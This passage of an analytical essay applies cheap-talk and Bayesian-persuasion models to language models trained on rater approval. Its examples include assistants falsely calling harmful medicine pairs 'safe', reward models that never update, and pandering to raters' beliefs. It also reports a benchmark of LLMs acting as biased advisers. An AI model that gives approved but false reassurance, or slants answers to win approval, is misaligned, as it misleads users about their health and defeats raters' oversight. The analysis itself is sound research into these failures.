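She may still regret individual decisions. If the right share is 48%, the adviser sends the top message and she invests 73%, although the middle message would have led her to invest 30%, which is closer. With b = 1/20, a lower message would have served her better in 10% of cases. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) points out that a rational receiver is fully aware that this happens. Her only alternative is to ignore the adviser, which would leave her worse off overall.

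### Lying without deceiving

Sobel defines lying, deception and damage separately. A message is a *lie* if its accepted meaning excludes what the sender believes to be true, regardless of how anyone reacts. A message *deceives* if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. More exactly, those beliefs must be a mixture of the beliefs the other message would have produced and beliefs that rule out the true state. A message does *damage* if another one would have led the receiver to a better decision.

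Inflated sales claims and glowing letters of recommendation are often lies that deceive nobody, because readers expect the exaggeration and discount it. A reader who ignores all messages can't be deceived by any of them. A true statement can deceive if the reader draws a false conclusion from it.

Sobel shows that every outcome of the Crawford–Sobel game can come about without lies or deception. The adviser can truthfully say that the right share lies between 7/15 and 1. If the right share is 48%, this message does damage but doesn't deceive, because the middle message would have ruled out the truth. The same outcome can also come about through lying. If the adviser says "90%" whenever the right share is in that interval, and the client knows he does this, his figure is nearly always false but she learns exactly as much. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) note in *Bayesian Bullshit* that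 the standard cheap-talk model contains no liars, since lying requires a shared understanding of what words mean, which Sobel had to add.

Rational readers can still be deceived in particular cases. Suppose an assistant answers "safe" for every harmless pair of medicines and for some harmful ones. A reader who knows this takes "safe" to mean "probably safe" and correctly estimates how often the answer is wrong. But when the assistant calls a harmful pair safe, the answer is a lie, and it deceives her because a warning would have brought her beliefs closer to the truth.

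Counting false statements is therefore not enough to measure a trained model's honesty. If all its users correct for its exaggerations, a model may lie constantly without misleading anyone. Drift comes closer to measuring deception because it counts only false answers that raters approve.

### A sender who only wants acceptance

Even the financial adviser cares somewhat about the truth. He wouldn't want a client who should hold 10% in stocks to hold 90%. A reward for approval provides no such restraint, since it is the same for an approved falsehood as for an approved truth. The closest economic model is a sender with *state-independent* preferences, whose payoff depends on what the receiver does and not on what is true.

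If the receiver can only accept or reject one proposal, such a sender can communicate nothing useful. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, consider a think tank that wants a lawmaker to pass a reform. If one message made the lawmaker more likely to pass it than another, the think tank would send that message whatever it knew. All the messages it uses must therefore work equally well, so the lawmaker's decision can't depend on them, and neither party does better than with no communication.

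This means that when an assistant's goal is to have its answer accepted, a rational reader's decision depends only on what she believed beforehand. If she thinks answers of this kind are reliable enough, she accepts them all, and otherwise she accepts none. A confident tone makes no difference, because she knows the assistant would use it whether or not the answer was right.

Cheap talk can still convey some information when there is more than one option. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, give the example of a seller with two products who doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The quality of each product and the buyer's value from walking away are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects quality 1/2 from either product and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product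 is better, the buyer expects 2/3 from that one and 1/3 from the other, and buys with probability 2/3. Both parties gain from the recommendation, and the seller has no reason to lie because recommending either product gives the same chance of a sale.

This doesn't depend on the seller being neutral between the products. Suppose all combinations of the two qualities form a square, and the seller reveals only which side of a line through the square the truth is on. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides, so the message that was more profitable at the start is less profitable at the end. At some angle in between, the two messages must be equally profitable, and there the seller can tell the truth without loss. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such an angle exists for any continuous state-independent payoff, however lopsided. In their example, a news network gains four times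 as much from exaggerating one scandal as from exaggerating another. Viewers raise their estimate of the more profitable scandal only slightly when the network plays it up, but they raise their estimate of the other scandal a lot when the network plays up that one.

The sender can't credibly reveal the thing it cares about. The buyer learns which product is better, but no message can convince her that both are excellent, and the seller would never admit that both are poor. Similarly, an assistant that wants its advice accepted could give a ranking of two treatments for a sore back that a rational user would believe. But it would have no reason to tell her that neither works if that made her less likely to accept its advice.

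Lipnowski and Ravid show how such a sender can gain credibility by making its favourite message less reliable. Suppose one of two reforms is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 0 if the lawmaker passes neither, 1 for reform 1 and 2 for reform 2. The lawmaker passes a reform only if it has at least a 3/4 chance of being good, and is indifferent at exactly 3/4. If the lawmaker followed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2, so complete honesty is not an equilibrium.

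In one equilibrium, however, the think tank always recommends reform 2 when it is good and also recommends it a third of the time when it is bad. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right exactly 3/4 of the time, and the lawmaker follows it half the time. A recommendation of reform 1 is always right, and the lawmaker always follows it. The think tank earns 1 on average whichever reform it recommends. As with the financial adviser, advice that goes against the sender's interest is the most informative.

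These equilibria are fragile. *Robust Communication* (2025) emphasises that a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state is indifferent between all the messages it uses in equilibrium, so it has no incentive to choose the honest one. The seller could recommend the worse product and sell just as much. For a model in training, indifference means that right and wrong recommendations earn equal rewards, so training leaves the mix of the two as it was in the starting model. If one recommendation earned slightly more, perhaps because it read better, training would push the model toward giving it in every case until raters responded. But Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that communication can survive some departures from their assumptions, such as a small chance that the expert's motives differ from what the listener expects.

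### A sender bound by a rule

If the think tank had to publish its rule for making recommendations and stick to it, its average payoff would rise from 1 to 5/3. It could use the same rule as before, but the lawmaker could follow every recommendation of reform 2 without worrying that the think tank would then always recommend it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study senders with this power to commit. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, the judge knows which one he chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result in full.

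With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. It then points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of these defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

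The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions. Her beliefs are correct on average, but she gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everyone. If the prosecutor could say whatever he liked after learning the truth, he would always say "guilty", and she would acquit everyone.

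A developer who releases a model with fixed weights commits to a rule, much as the prosecutor does. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their theory to comparable cases, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading policy or an agency that sets a fixed procedure for scoring hospitals.

But unlike the judge, a user who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether the answer "safe" comes from a model that gives false reassurance in 3/7 of harmful cases or in all of them. Published error rates would help, but the developer can replace the weights at any time. Frechette (2017) described an experiment in which commitment is a matter of degree. A sender chooses a reporting rule, which the receiver sees, then learns the color of a ball and may secretly revise the rule. The message comes from the original rule with probability ρ. When ρ = 0, this is cheap talk, and when ρ = 1, it is Bayesian persuasion. A developer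 who publishes test results but updates the model every few weeks falls between the two.

More commitment would not necessarily make answers more truthful, either. If a developer wanted only for readers to accept the answers, and everyone knew its rule, it would choose a rule like the prosecutor's, with as much false reassurance as readers would tolerate before they stopped accepting.

### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

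The benchmark *Truthful AI Advisors* puts language models in the position of the financial adviser. Each prompt gives the model a state to six decimal places, the bias b and the payoff rule, and asks for one short message to the receiver. The researchers tested four older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four reasoning models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They ran each model at five levels of bias, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and wording, and collected 39,569 responses in all. A statistical program played the receiver and learned from these responses which states each message tended to accompany.

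The table compares the messages to the most informative equilibrium. Informativeness is 0 for babbling and 1 for messages that show which twentieth of the range contains the state. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its responses.

| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Informativeness in equilibrium | Informativeness of models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
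| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but remained far more informative than any equilibrium allows. Experiments with human senders have often found the same tendency. The models mostly followed a mechanical rule, reporting the state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of exactly ω + b. It made almost no difference whether the prompt told the model to maximise its payoff or stressed honesty.

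If the number is a claim about the state, these messages are lies in Sobel's sense. One could also read it as a recommended action, in which case the message states the sender's preferred action. The messages did not deceive the statistical receiver, which learned to subtract the bias. A *credulous* receiver, who takes messages at face value, would have chosen the action the sender preferred.

Lack of ability doesn't fully explain the models' failure to play the equilibrium. When the prompt gave the equilibrium number of intervals, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older models practically never did. Some of the reasoning models' success may be recall of a textbook formula. When the prompt gave a number of intervals too large to be possible, only Gemini 3.5 Flash stated correct intervals with any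 regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

These results are not strong evidence of honesty, because the receiver had already learned how to interpret each model's messages, so vagueness could only hurt the sender. At a bias of 0.12, a sender loses 0.014 on average by revealing the state and 0.050 by playing the equilibrium. *Truthful AI Advisors* acknowledges that the experiment can't show what the models would do where vagueness pays. The payoffs also appeared only in the prompt, not in training, so the benchmark measures how models respond to a described conflict of interest and is little evidence of what they would learn from an approval reward.

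### What the reader has to know

In both cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion, if a reader accepts an answer only when it is at least 50% likely to be true, and judges that probability correctly, then on average no more than half of the answers she accepts are false. This holds whatever the sender wants and whether or not it can commit in advance to a rule for what it will say. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example reaches this limit exactly, and they prove that no other form of communication would serve him better.

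The toy model of approval in the previous section goes far beyond this limit. When 10% of answers are checked and optimisation is strongest, about 96% of the answers raters approve are false. A rational rater would have stopped approving unchecked answers long before that point. The economists' receiver has what Crawford and Sobel call rational expectations, meaning she knows the sender's incentives and allows for them.

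A single number, b, describes the financial adviser's incentives, but a reader of an assistant's answers would need to know how much approval counted in its training and how that affected its answers on the subject at hand. The effect may differ between drug interactions and tax law, and may change with the next update. Before deciding how far to trust the assistant's answer that aspirin and ibuprofen are safe together, a rater would need to know how often the current version of the model says this about medicines that interact.

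## Raters who do not adjust, and advisers that learn by trial and error

In the theory of cheap talk, readers allow for an adviser's incentives, so exaggeration doesn't mislead them on average. In practice, some investors discount a glowing report from a bank's analyst, while others take it at face value and buy the stock. An adviser can gain by exaggerating when some readers take its claims at face value.

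### One forecast, two kinds of reader

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study an analyst who publishes one forecast for a whole market. Suppose a share is worth x dollars, and the analyst wants the market's average estimate to be b dollars higher. A fraction α of readers are credulous and believe the published figure m. The others understand the analyst's incentives and work out x. The average estimate is

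α · m + (1 − α) · x,

which equals x + b when m = x + b/α.

If the share is worth $100, b is $5 and half of the readers are credulous, the analyst publishes a forecast of $110. Credulous readers believe it and overpay, while sophisticated readers subtract $10, arrive at the true value and lose nothing. The average estimate is $105, which is what the analyst wanted, so this is an equilibrium.

If only a tenth of readers are credulous, the analyst has to publish $150 to get the same average. Fewer readers are fooled, but each by much more, so the average squared error across all readers, α · (b/α)² = b²/α, doubles whenever the credulous share halves. Teaching some readers to discount forecasts therefore protects them but increases the error of those who remain credulous. The formula can't hold for very small shares, because with one credulous reader in a thousand the forecast would be $5,100,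 which even a trusting person would doubt.

In the standard cheap-talk model, bias only reduces the adviser's credibility, so a bank would gain by separating its analysts from its dealmakers to remove the conflict of interest. When some readers are credulous, the bank gets the average estimate it wants, so it doesn't have this reason to separate the two groups. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible case for making the separation compulsory, since it would protect credulous investors without affecting the others.

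An assistant usually answers one person at a time. If that person is credulous with probability α, there is again an equilibrium with an exaggeration of b/α, but now the exaggeration also hurts the adviser. Its average loss is b²(1/α − 1). When α is one tenth, this is nine times what it would lose if every reader knew the truth. Exaggerating less wouldn't help, because a sophisticated reader would still subtract b/α and end up with too low an estimate.

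### When exaggeration has a limit and a price

Stock prices have no upper limit, but an adviser can't recommend putting more than 100% of savings in stocks. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies bounded cases like the second, where misrepresenting what it knows has a downside for the sender, such as penalties after random audits, the effort of falsifying records or a dislike of lying.

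The financial adviser from the previous section wants the client to invest five percentage points more than is best for her. Kartik solves this example with a penalty for lying of k · (m − ω)², where m is the share the adviser recommends and ω is the right one. With k = 1/4, the formulas give an equilibrium in which the adviser exaggerates by an amount that rises toward 20 points. If the right share is 32%, he says 50%, and the client correctly infers 32%. If he honestly said 32%, she would infer 16%. He therefore keeps exaggerating and incurring the penalty, even though she isn't deceived.

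This works only until his recommendation reaches 100%, the highest he can give. Whenever the right share is above about 80%, he says 100%, and the client invests about 90%. Kartik proves that some bunching at the top remains in this example however high the cost of lying is. Even so, the client's average loss is only about 0.0007, compared with 0.016 in the best equilibrium of pure cheap talk, which has no lying costs.

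Credulous readers affect the sender much as a lying cost does, because a credulous reader who believes a wild exaggeration does something that even the sender doesn't want. If the reader is credulous with probability q, the sender faces the same kind of problem as one with a lying cost of weight q/(1 − q), except that the sender's loss from credulous readers is smallest when it exaggerates slightly instead of telling the truth.

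A higher lying cost k also helps credulous readers, because it reduces the adviser's exaggeration. In the example, the exaggeration is at most b/k where the adviser still reveals the state, so raising k from 1/4 to 5 would lower that limit from 20 percentage points to one. Unless k is high, advice that is very informative to readers who know how to interpret it can badly mislead everyone else.

### How people behave in the laboratory

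Experiments suggest that many people are somewhere between credulous and fully sophisticated. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, had people play a simplified version of the Crawford–Sobel game. Messages became less informative as the two sides' interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than they would in the most informative equilibrium. Messages carried information even when babbling was the only equilibrium.

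Overtrust may not have lowered the receivers' payoffs much in this experiment, because the messages were more informative than the theory predicts. Average payoffs for both sides were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. Cai and Wang tried two explanations of the behaviour. One sorts players into types by how they reason, and the other assumes that players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more.

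An aversion to lying would also explain why senders reveal so much. In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders could talk for free or spend money to make their claims more credible. They preferred free talk, and those with a high state to report spent money only when interests diverged further. Kartik's model of lying costs fitted the data best of the models the researchers compared.

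The evidence on receivers is less consistent. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites some work in which receivers gave biased messages too much weight and other work in which they discounted them too heavily, so we should not assume that all raters are gullible. The laboratory results are also a poor guide to training in one respect, because human senders limit the damage from overtrust by being more honest than their incentives require, and training against a reward has no comparable restraint.

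### A reward model as a receiver that never updates

In a basic RLHF run, developers fit the reward model once and then train the assistant against it. If the assistant starts calling every pair of medicines safe, the reward model still scores "safe" as highly as it did when that answer was usually right. The reward model is therefore a receiver that does not adjust, however sophisticated the original raters were.

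The equilibrium limits in the previous section don't apply here, because the adviser learns but the raters don't adjust. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that a learner has an ordinary optimisation problem when its opponent's strategy is fixed, but not when the opponent also learns. The reward-gap calculation therefore applies to an adviser trained on fixed raters.

When all investors are credulous (α = 1), the analyst in Kartik and colleagues' model adds only $5 to his forecast, because he doesn't want the market to overshoot by more than that. A frozen reward model trained on approval is worse in this respect if a more reassuring answer always scores higher, because the assistant then has no reason to stop making its answers more reassuring.

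### Collecting ratings again

Developers can collect new comparisons on the assistant's latest answers and refit the reward model. This corrects mistakes that the reward model makes but the raters don't. For example, if the assistant has learned to produce a string of rare tokens because the reward model scores it highly, raters will reject the string, and the next reward model will give it a low score.

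New ratings don't correct mistakes that the new raters share with the old ones. The toy model of approval shows this when the new raters are exactly as credulous as the old ones, 10% of answers are checked, the reward gap is 0.08 and the optimisation strength is 10. If developers penalise departures from the original model in every round, the second round ends where the first did, with 49% of answers false. If they penalise departures from the latest model instead, each round multiplies the odds of a false answer by 2.2 again. The false share rises to 68% after two rounds, 83% after three and 96% after five, the same as after one round at five times the optimisation strength.

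When raters do adjust, how quickly they adjust matters a great deal. Suppose half of the pairs of medicines that users ask about are harmless and half are harmful, and the assistant answers either "safe" or with a warning. At the start it says "safe" for 90% of harmless pairs and 10% of harmful ones. Raters can't check individual answers, but after each round the developer tells them what share of "safe" answers were right. They always approve 80% of warnings. They approve every "safe" while that share is at least three quarters, and if it falls lower, they reject every "safe" in the next round. The optimisation strength is again 10, with the penalty measured from the latest model.

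| After round | Raters' response to "safe" in that round | "Safe" for harmless pairs | "Safe" for harmful pairs | Share of "safe" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | Approve | 99% | 45% | 69% |
| 2 | Reject | 2% | 0.03% | 99% |
| 3 | Approve | 14% | 0.2% | 99% |
| 4 | Approve | 55% | 1.5% | 97% |
| 5 | Approve | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Raters are always reacting to an earlier version of the assistant, so its behavior returns to where it started every five rounds. At one point in the cycle it falsely reassures users about nearly half of the harmful pairs, and a round later it warns them about almost everything.

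If raters knew the current version's record and responded at once, the cycle would disappear. False reassurance would stop rising when a quarter of "safe" answers were wrong, which happens when the assistant says "safe" for about a third of harmful pairs. At that point raters would approve "safe" just often enough that it brought the same average reward as a warning. Quick adjustment would limit false reassurance to what raters will tolerate, as the theory of persuasion predicts, but wouldn't eliminate it.

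Training doesn't make the assistant better at telling harmless pairs from harmful ones in either case. Saying "safe" earns the same reward for both kinds of pair, so each round multiplies the odds of saying it by the same factor. Raters can adjust how much they trust an answer in general, but to reward it only when it is true, they would need some information about the particular case.

### A sender that learns against a well-informed receiver

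*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) has the most encouraging result about learned advice. It replaces the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game with a Q-learner, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and keeps the receiver rational. The simulations use 21 possible states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and 21 messages.

The algorithm keeps a table that estimates the payoff from sending each message in each state. Each period it sees the state, sends a message and receives a payoff, then moves the estimate for that state and message 5% of the way toward that payoff. It chooses messages with higher estimated payoffs much more often, but sometimes experiments by sending one at random. The receiver knows the algorithm's current policy, but not whether a particular message is an experiment. It chooses the average of the states that might have produced the message.

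Suppose first that the two sides want the same thing and the algorithm starts by babbling, so the receiver chooses 0.5 after every message. By chance, the algorithm starts to send one message slightly more often when the state is 0.8. The receiver's response to that message rises slightly above 0.5, so sending it earns a higher reward at 0.8 and a lower one at low states. The algorithm then sends it more often at 0.8 and less often at low states, which raises the response further. The chance difference grows until the message conveys information about the state and the algorithm is no longer babbling.

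Calvano and colleagues prove that any policy the algorithm settles on must be highly informative. They measure the available surplus on a scale from 0% for babbling to 100% for full revelation. With 21 states, the guaranteed minimum is 98%, and it approaches 100% as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the final scores ranged from 98.0% to 99.5%.

None of the runs reached 100%, even when the algorithm started by revealing everything, because the algorithm experiments. Any message might be random, so the receiver hedges by choosing something closer to 0.5. When the state is near 0 or 1, the algorithm then gains by exaggerating to offset the hedging, and neighbouring states at each end come to share a message.

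### Why a biased sender never settles

When the sender's ideal action is higher than the receiver's, Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is a stable outcome of learning, unless the bias is too small to matter. Equilibria with a few broad intervals usually leave some messages unused. The sender still tries these occasionally as experiments, with equal probability in every state, so the receiver responds to them with roughly 0.5. With a bias of 0.1, that response is the sender's ideal action when the state is 0.4, so the sender starts using an unused message there and the equilibrium breaks down. If the sender instead spreads several messages over the same interval, small differences between them grow until the pattern collapses.

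In the simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared one or more messages permanently. Below them, the policy kept changing in what Calvano and colleagues call an "escalator". Suppose each low state has its own message and the bias is 0.1. When the state is 0.30, the sender does best if the receiver chooses 0.40, so it learns to use the message that belongs to a higher state. It does the same in the other low states. Eventually the sender rarely uses the message that belonged to the lowest state, so the receiver again responds to it with about 0.5. The sender then switches to that message in states near the middle, because it now uses their previous messages in lower states too, and the cycle repeats.

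Although the language kept changing, it conveyed more information to the receiver than the best equilibrium would, and both sides had higher average payoffs. With a bias of 0.1, the best equilibrium of the standard game has only two intervals, and the sender's average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it revealed everything. A rational sender can't obtain that gain, because it would exaggerate as soon as the receiver believed it. The algorithm also exaggerates, but only as fast as it learns, and the receiver reinterprets its messages at every step. Slow learning therefore gives the sender some of the credibility that a binding commitment would.

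### Whether the result carries over to training

The favourable result depends on a receiver that keeps up with the sender. Calvano and colleagues show that their theorems still hold if the receiver also has to learn, provided it learns much faster than the sender. Training against a frozen reward model reverses the speeds, because the assistant changes with every update while the receiver stays the same until someone collects new ratings. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver lags behind, the sender would over-correct against outdated responses and send increasingly extreme messages. The cycles might then widen or collapse into babbling. They haven't tested this, but the cycle in the table above, which swings between reassurance and warnings, resembles what they describe.

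A faster receiver would not be enough, however. The escalator conveys information because the sender's preferred action changes with the state, from 0.40 when the state is 0.30 to 0.70 when it is 0.60. An assistant rewarded only for approval does best with a "yes" in every state. Babbling also unravels because payoffs vary with the state. Calvano and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to assistants whose reward also includes some measure of correctness. Even for those assistants, a table of 21 states and 21 messages is much simpler than a language model.

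The result can hold even when some receivers are credulous. Calvano and colleagues saw the same patterns in simulations when they added some receivers who took messages at face value, or a small penalty for departing from literal meanings. The algorithm also tended to learn the natural vocabulary, in which the message names the state. But most receivers in their model still know the policy, whereas a frozen reward model replaces all the receivers and does not adjust to the policy.

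Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulate the same game with a reinforcement learning algorithm on each side. The sender and receiver converge to strategies close to the equilibrium that is best on average, and communicate about as much as any equilibrium allows. This holds across different learning settings and versions of the game. The receiver can thus learn what messages mean while the sender is learning to use them, without knowing the sender's policy in advance.

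Retraining the reward model alongside the assistant may not be enough, because the reward model lacks the feedback that the receiver gets in Condorelli and Furlan's game. The receiver learns from its own payoff, which depends on how close its action was to the true state. If it takes an inflated message at face value, its payoff falls and it learns to discount such messages. A reward model refitted to new ratings learns only what raters approved. If they approved the false all-clear about aspirin and ibuprofen in the first round and nobody has told them it was wrong, they will probably approve it again.

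## Competing for a reputation as the informed adviser

Most raters know something about the subject. Someone who couldn't explain how ibuprofen interferes with aspirin may still have heard that painkillers and heart medicines don't always mix, and may use this to judge which answer comes from the better-informed source. In models of *reputational cheap talk*, the adviser wants the listener to think he is well informed. This often leads to *pandering*, which means slanting a report toward what the listener already finds likely, even though the desire to appear informed seems to favour the truth.

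### Workers who guess what the boss thinks

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) studies firms that judge their workers subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model. A boss wants a worker to estimate something, such as the best value for a design setting, and nobody will ever learn the right value for certain. The boss has a rough estimate, so she pays the worker according to how close his estimate comes to hers. Careful work brings his estimate closer to the truth and therefore, on average, closer to hers, so the payment encourages effort, but it also encourages him to find out what she thinks.

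Suppose the right value is 50, the boss's estimate is 60 and the worker's careful study gives 52. If he has overheard her estimate, he earns most by reporting 60. If she thinks he reached that figure independently, she becomes more confident in an estimate that is 10 too high.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

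Overcoming Bias also objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, whereas in Prendergast's model a boss should hide her opinion until the worker has reported. People who use AI assistants often reveal their opinions too, by including their own guess in the question.

### Why a later check doesn't guarantee honesty

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) consider a more favourable case, in which the listener eventually learns the truth and compares it with the adviser's report. Even then, full honesty is usually not an equilibrium.

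Their simplest model has two possible states, such as a pair of medicines being safe or harmful. In this example, a rater believes that 80% of the pairs people ask about are safe. An adviser studies one pair and gets an indication that it is safe or harmful. Half of all advisers are skilled, and their indications are right 80% of the time. The others' indications are right 50% of the time. The adviser doesn't know whether he is skilled, so he expects his indication to be right 65% of the time. He wants the rater to think he is skilled.

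Suppose the indication is "harmful". Because harmful pairs are uncommon and his indications are often wrong, the probability that this pair is harmful is only

0.2 × 0.65 / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35) ≈ 32%.

If the rater expects honest reports, she will think the adviser 62% likely to be skilled when his report turns out right and 29% likely when it turns out wrong. On average, she will think him 39% likely to be skilled if he gives a warning and 51% likely if he says "safe", so he does better by saying "safe", which she already believed.

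In this model, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if

1 − a ≤ q ≤ a,

where q is the rater's initial probability that the pair is safe and a is the average accuracy of advisers' indications. With a = 65%, a rater who starts at 80% is too confident for honesty to pay. If the average accuracy were 85%, an indication of harm would make harm 59% likely, and the adviser would report it.

When q is outside this range, the only equilibrium is babbling, so the rater learns nothing from the adviser even though she checks every report afterwards.

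Scoring the adviser by how often he is right wouldn't solve the problem. He would be right 80% of the time if he always said "safe", but only 65% of the time if he reported his indications. But then the rater can't learn from his answers which pairs are riskier than usual, and a 32% chance of harm, instead of 20%, might be reason enough to call a pharmacist.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that if the adviser's indication can take a continuous range of values instead of only two, full honesty fails for nearly all combinations of prior beliefs and payoffs. In their main examples, the adviser gains by shading his report toward the expected value, because the listener tends to attribute an extreme prediction to poor information. In one case, the quantity follows a bell curve and the adviser reports only whether his indication is above or below the expected value. As in Crawford and Sobel's model,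 a rational listener isn't misled on average but gets less information than the adviser has.

An adviser who knows how skilled he is may instead have an incentive to exaggerate. Skilled advisers hold extreme beliefs more often, so if the listener expects him to report truthfully, exaggerating his estimate makes him look more skilled. Asking an assistant how confident it is and then rewarding it for seeming knowledgeable could therefore produce overconfidence.

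Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in the laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honest reports, though the experiment also produced behaviour that standard theory doesn't predict.

### How feedback reduces slant

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) applies similar reasoning to the news. A reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is will reasonably think better of it when its reports match what she already believed. Newspapers therefore slant their reports toward their readers' beliefs, even when this leaves everyone worse off. In the model, newspapers slant less when readers receive independent evidence about what happened.

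The medicines example shows how much such evidence can matter. Suppose the rater never learns the truth but expects honest reports. Skilled advisers would say "safe" 68% of the time and other advisers 50%, so saying "safe" gives the adviser a reputation of 58%, while a warning gives him 39%. He then does best to say "safe" even if he knows for certain that the pair is harmful.

An adviser who is certain of harm will warn the rater if she learns the truth in more than 36% of cases. An adviser who is 90% sure will warn her only if she learns it in more than 41% of cases. An adviser who considers harm only 32% likely won't warn her however often she learns the truth. Feedback therefore makes it worthwhile to report strong evidence against the rater's belief, but not weak evidence.

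### When the adviser may know nothing

A language model can answer a question fluently without knowing the answer. Srivastava and colleagues study this by adding an uninformed sender to the Crawford–Sobel game. They find that this sender affects what informed senders say, which can even help the receiver.

Suppose a financial adviser wants his client to invest 20 percentage points more in stocks than is best for her, and he can say only "low" or "high". If the client knows he is informed, he says "low" only when the right share is below 10%, and she then invests 5%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the adviser knows nothing and wants her to invest as little as possible, so he always says "low".

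A client who hears "low" now invests 24%, because the adviser may be ignorant. Informed advisers prefer this to 5%, so they say "low" whenever the right share is below 23%. She learns more from their messages because they divide the range more evenly. By the paper's formulas, her average loss falls from 0.061 to 0.054, even though one adviser in ten knows nothing. If the ignorant adviser instead wants her to invest as much as possible, both she and the informed adviser are worse off.

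### One chatbot that knows and one that guesses

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that competition needn't change how advisers behave, even though a rater who compares two answers could in principle use each adviser to expose the other. Each adviser behaves as he would alone if the advisers' signals are independent given the truth and each adviser's payoff is an average over how able he and his rivals might be. This result doesn't cover contests in which the adviser with the best reputation takes the whole prize.

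Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, find that when an evaluator compares two experts, both can be honest if they start with equal reputations. If one starts with a better reputation, that expert may misreport to make the comparison less informative.

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model the side-by-side rating of two chatbots. The *expert* has access to a source that contains the answer. The *guesser* doesn't, but can still produce a plausible answer. A human rater (the "judge") sees both answers and must pick one. She wants to pick the expert, and each chatbot is rewarded only if she picks it.

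Suppose the question is when a company was founded, and every year from 1900 to 2000 is equally likely. The rater vaguely remembers the year but may be off by up to 30 years in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Hörner and Onuchic measure the largest possible error, e, as a fraction of half the range of answers, so here e = 30/50 = 0.6.

In the best equilibrium for the rater, the expert gives the true year and the guesser picks a year at random, so false answers are spread over the century just as true ones are. The rater then tests each answer for *consistency*, meaning whether it is within 30 years of her recollection. If the company dates from 1985 and she recalls 1970, a guess of 1930 fails, and she knows that 1985 is right. If the guess is 1950, both answers pass, and she can't tell which is right because she is equally likely to recall 1970 whether the true year is 1950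 or 1985.

The guesser's best answer depends on how she breaks such ties. If she tosses a coin, the guesser wants the answer that passes the test most often. 1950 passes 58% of the time, because her recollection is often within 30 years of the middle of the century, while 2000 passes only 30% of the time. So the guesser would always say 1950, which is pandering. A rater who noticed this would stop trusting that answer, so random guesses and coin tosses can't form an equilibrium.

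The rater can remove the advantage of 1950 by breaking ties in favour of the less expected answer, the one further from the middle of the range. She loses nothing by doing this, since she considers both answers equally likely to be true. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how often each guess must win ties for all guesses to earn the same reward.

| Guess | Chance of passing the test | Chance of winning if a coin decides ties | Share of ties it must win | Resulting chance of winning |
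|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 58% | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| 1925 or 1975 | 50% | 25% | 48% | 24% |
| 1900 or 2000 | 30% | 15% | 80% | 24% |

One rule that achieves this depends only on whichever consistent answer is further from 1950. The rater picks that answer with a probability that rises from 50% at 1950 to 1 − e/3, or 80%, at either end of the century. The guesser then has no reason to prefer safe answers.

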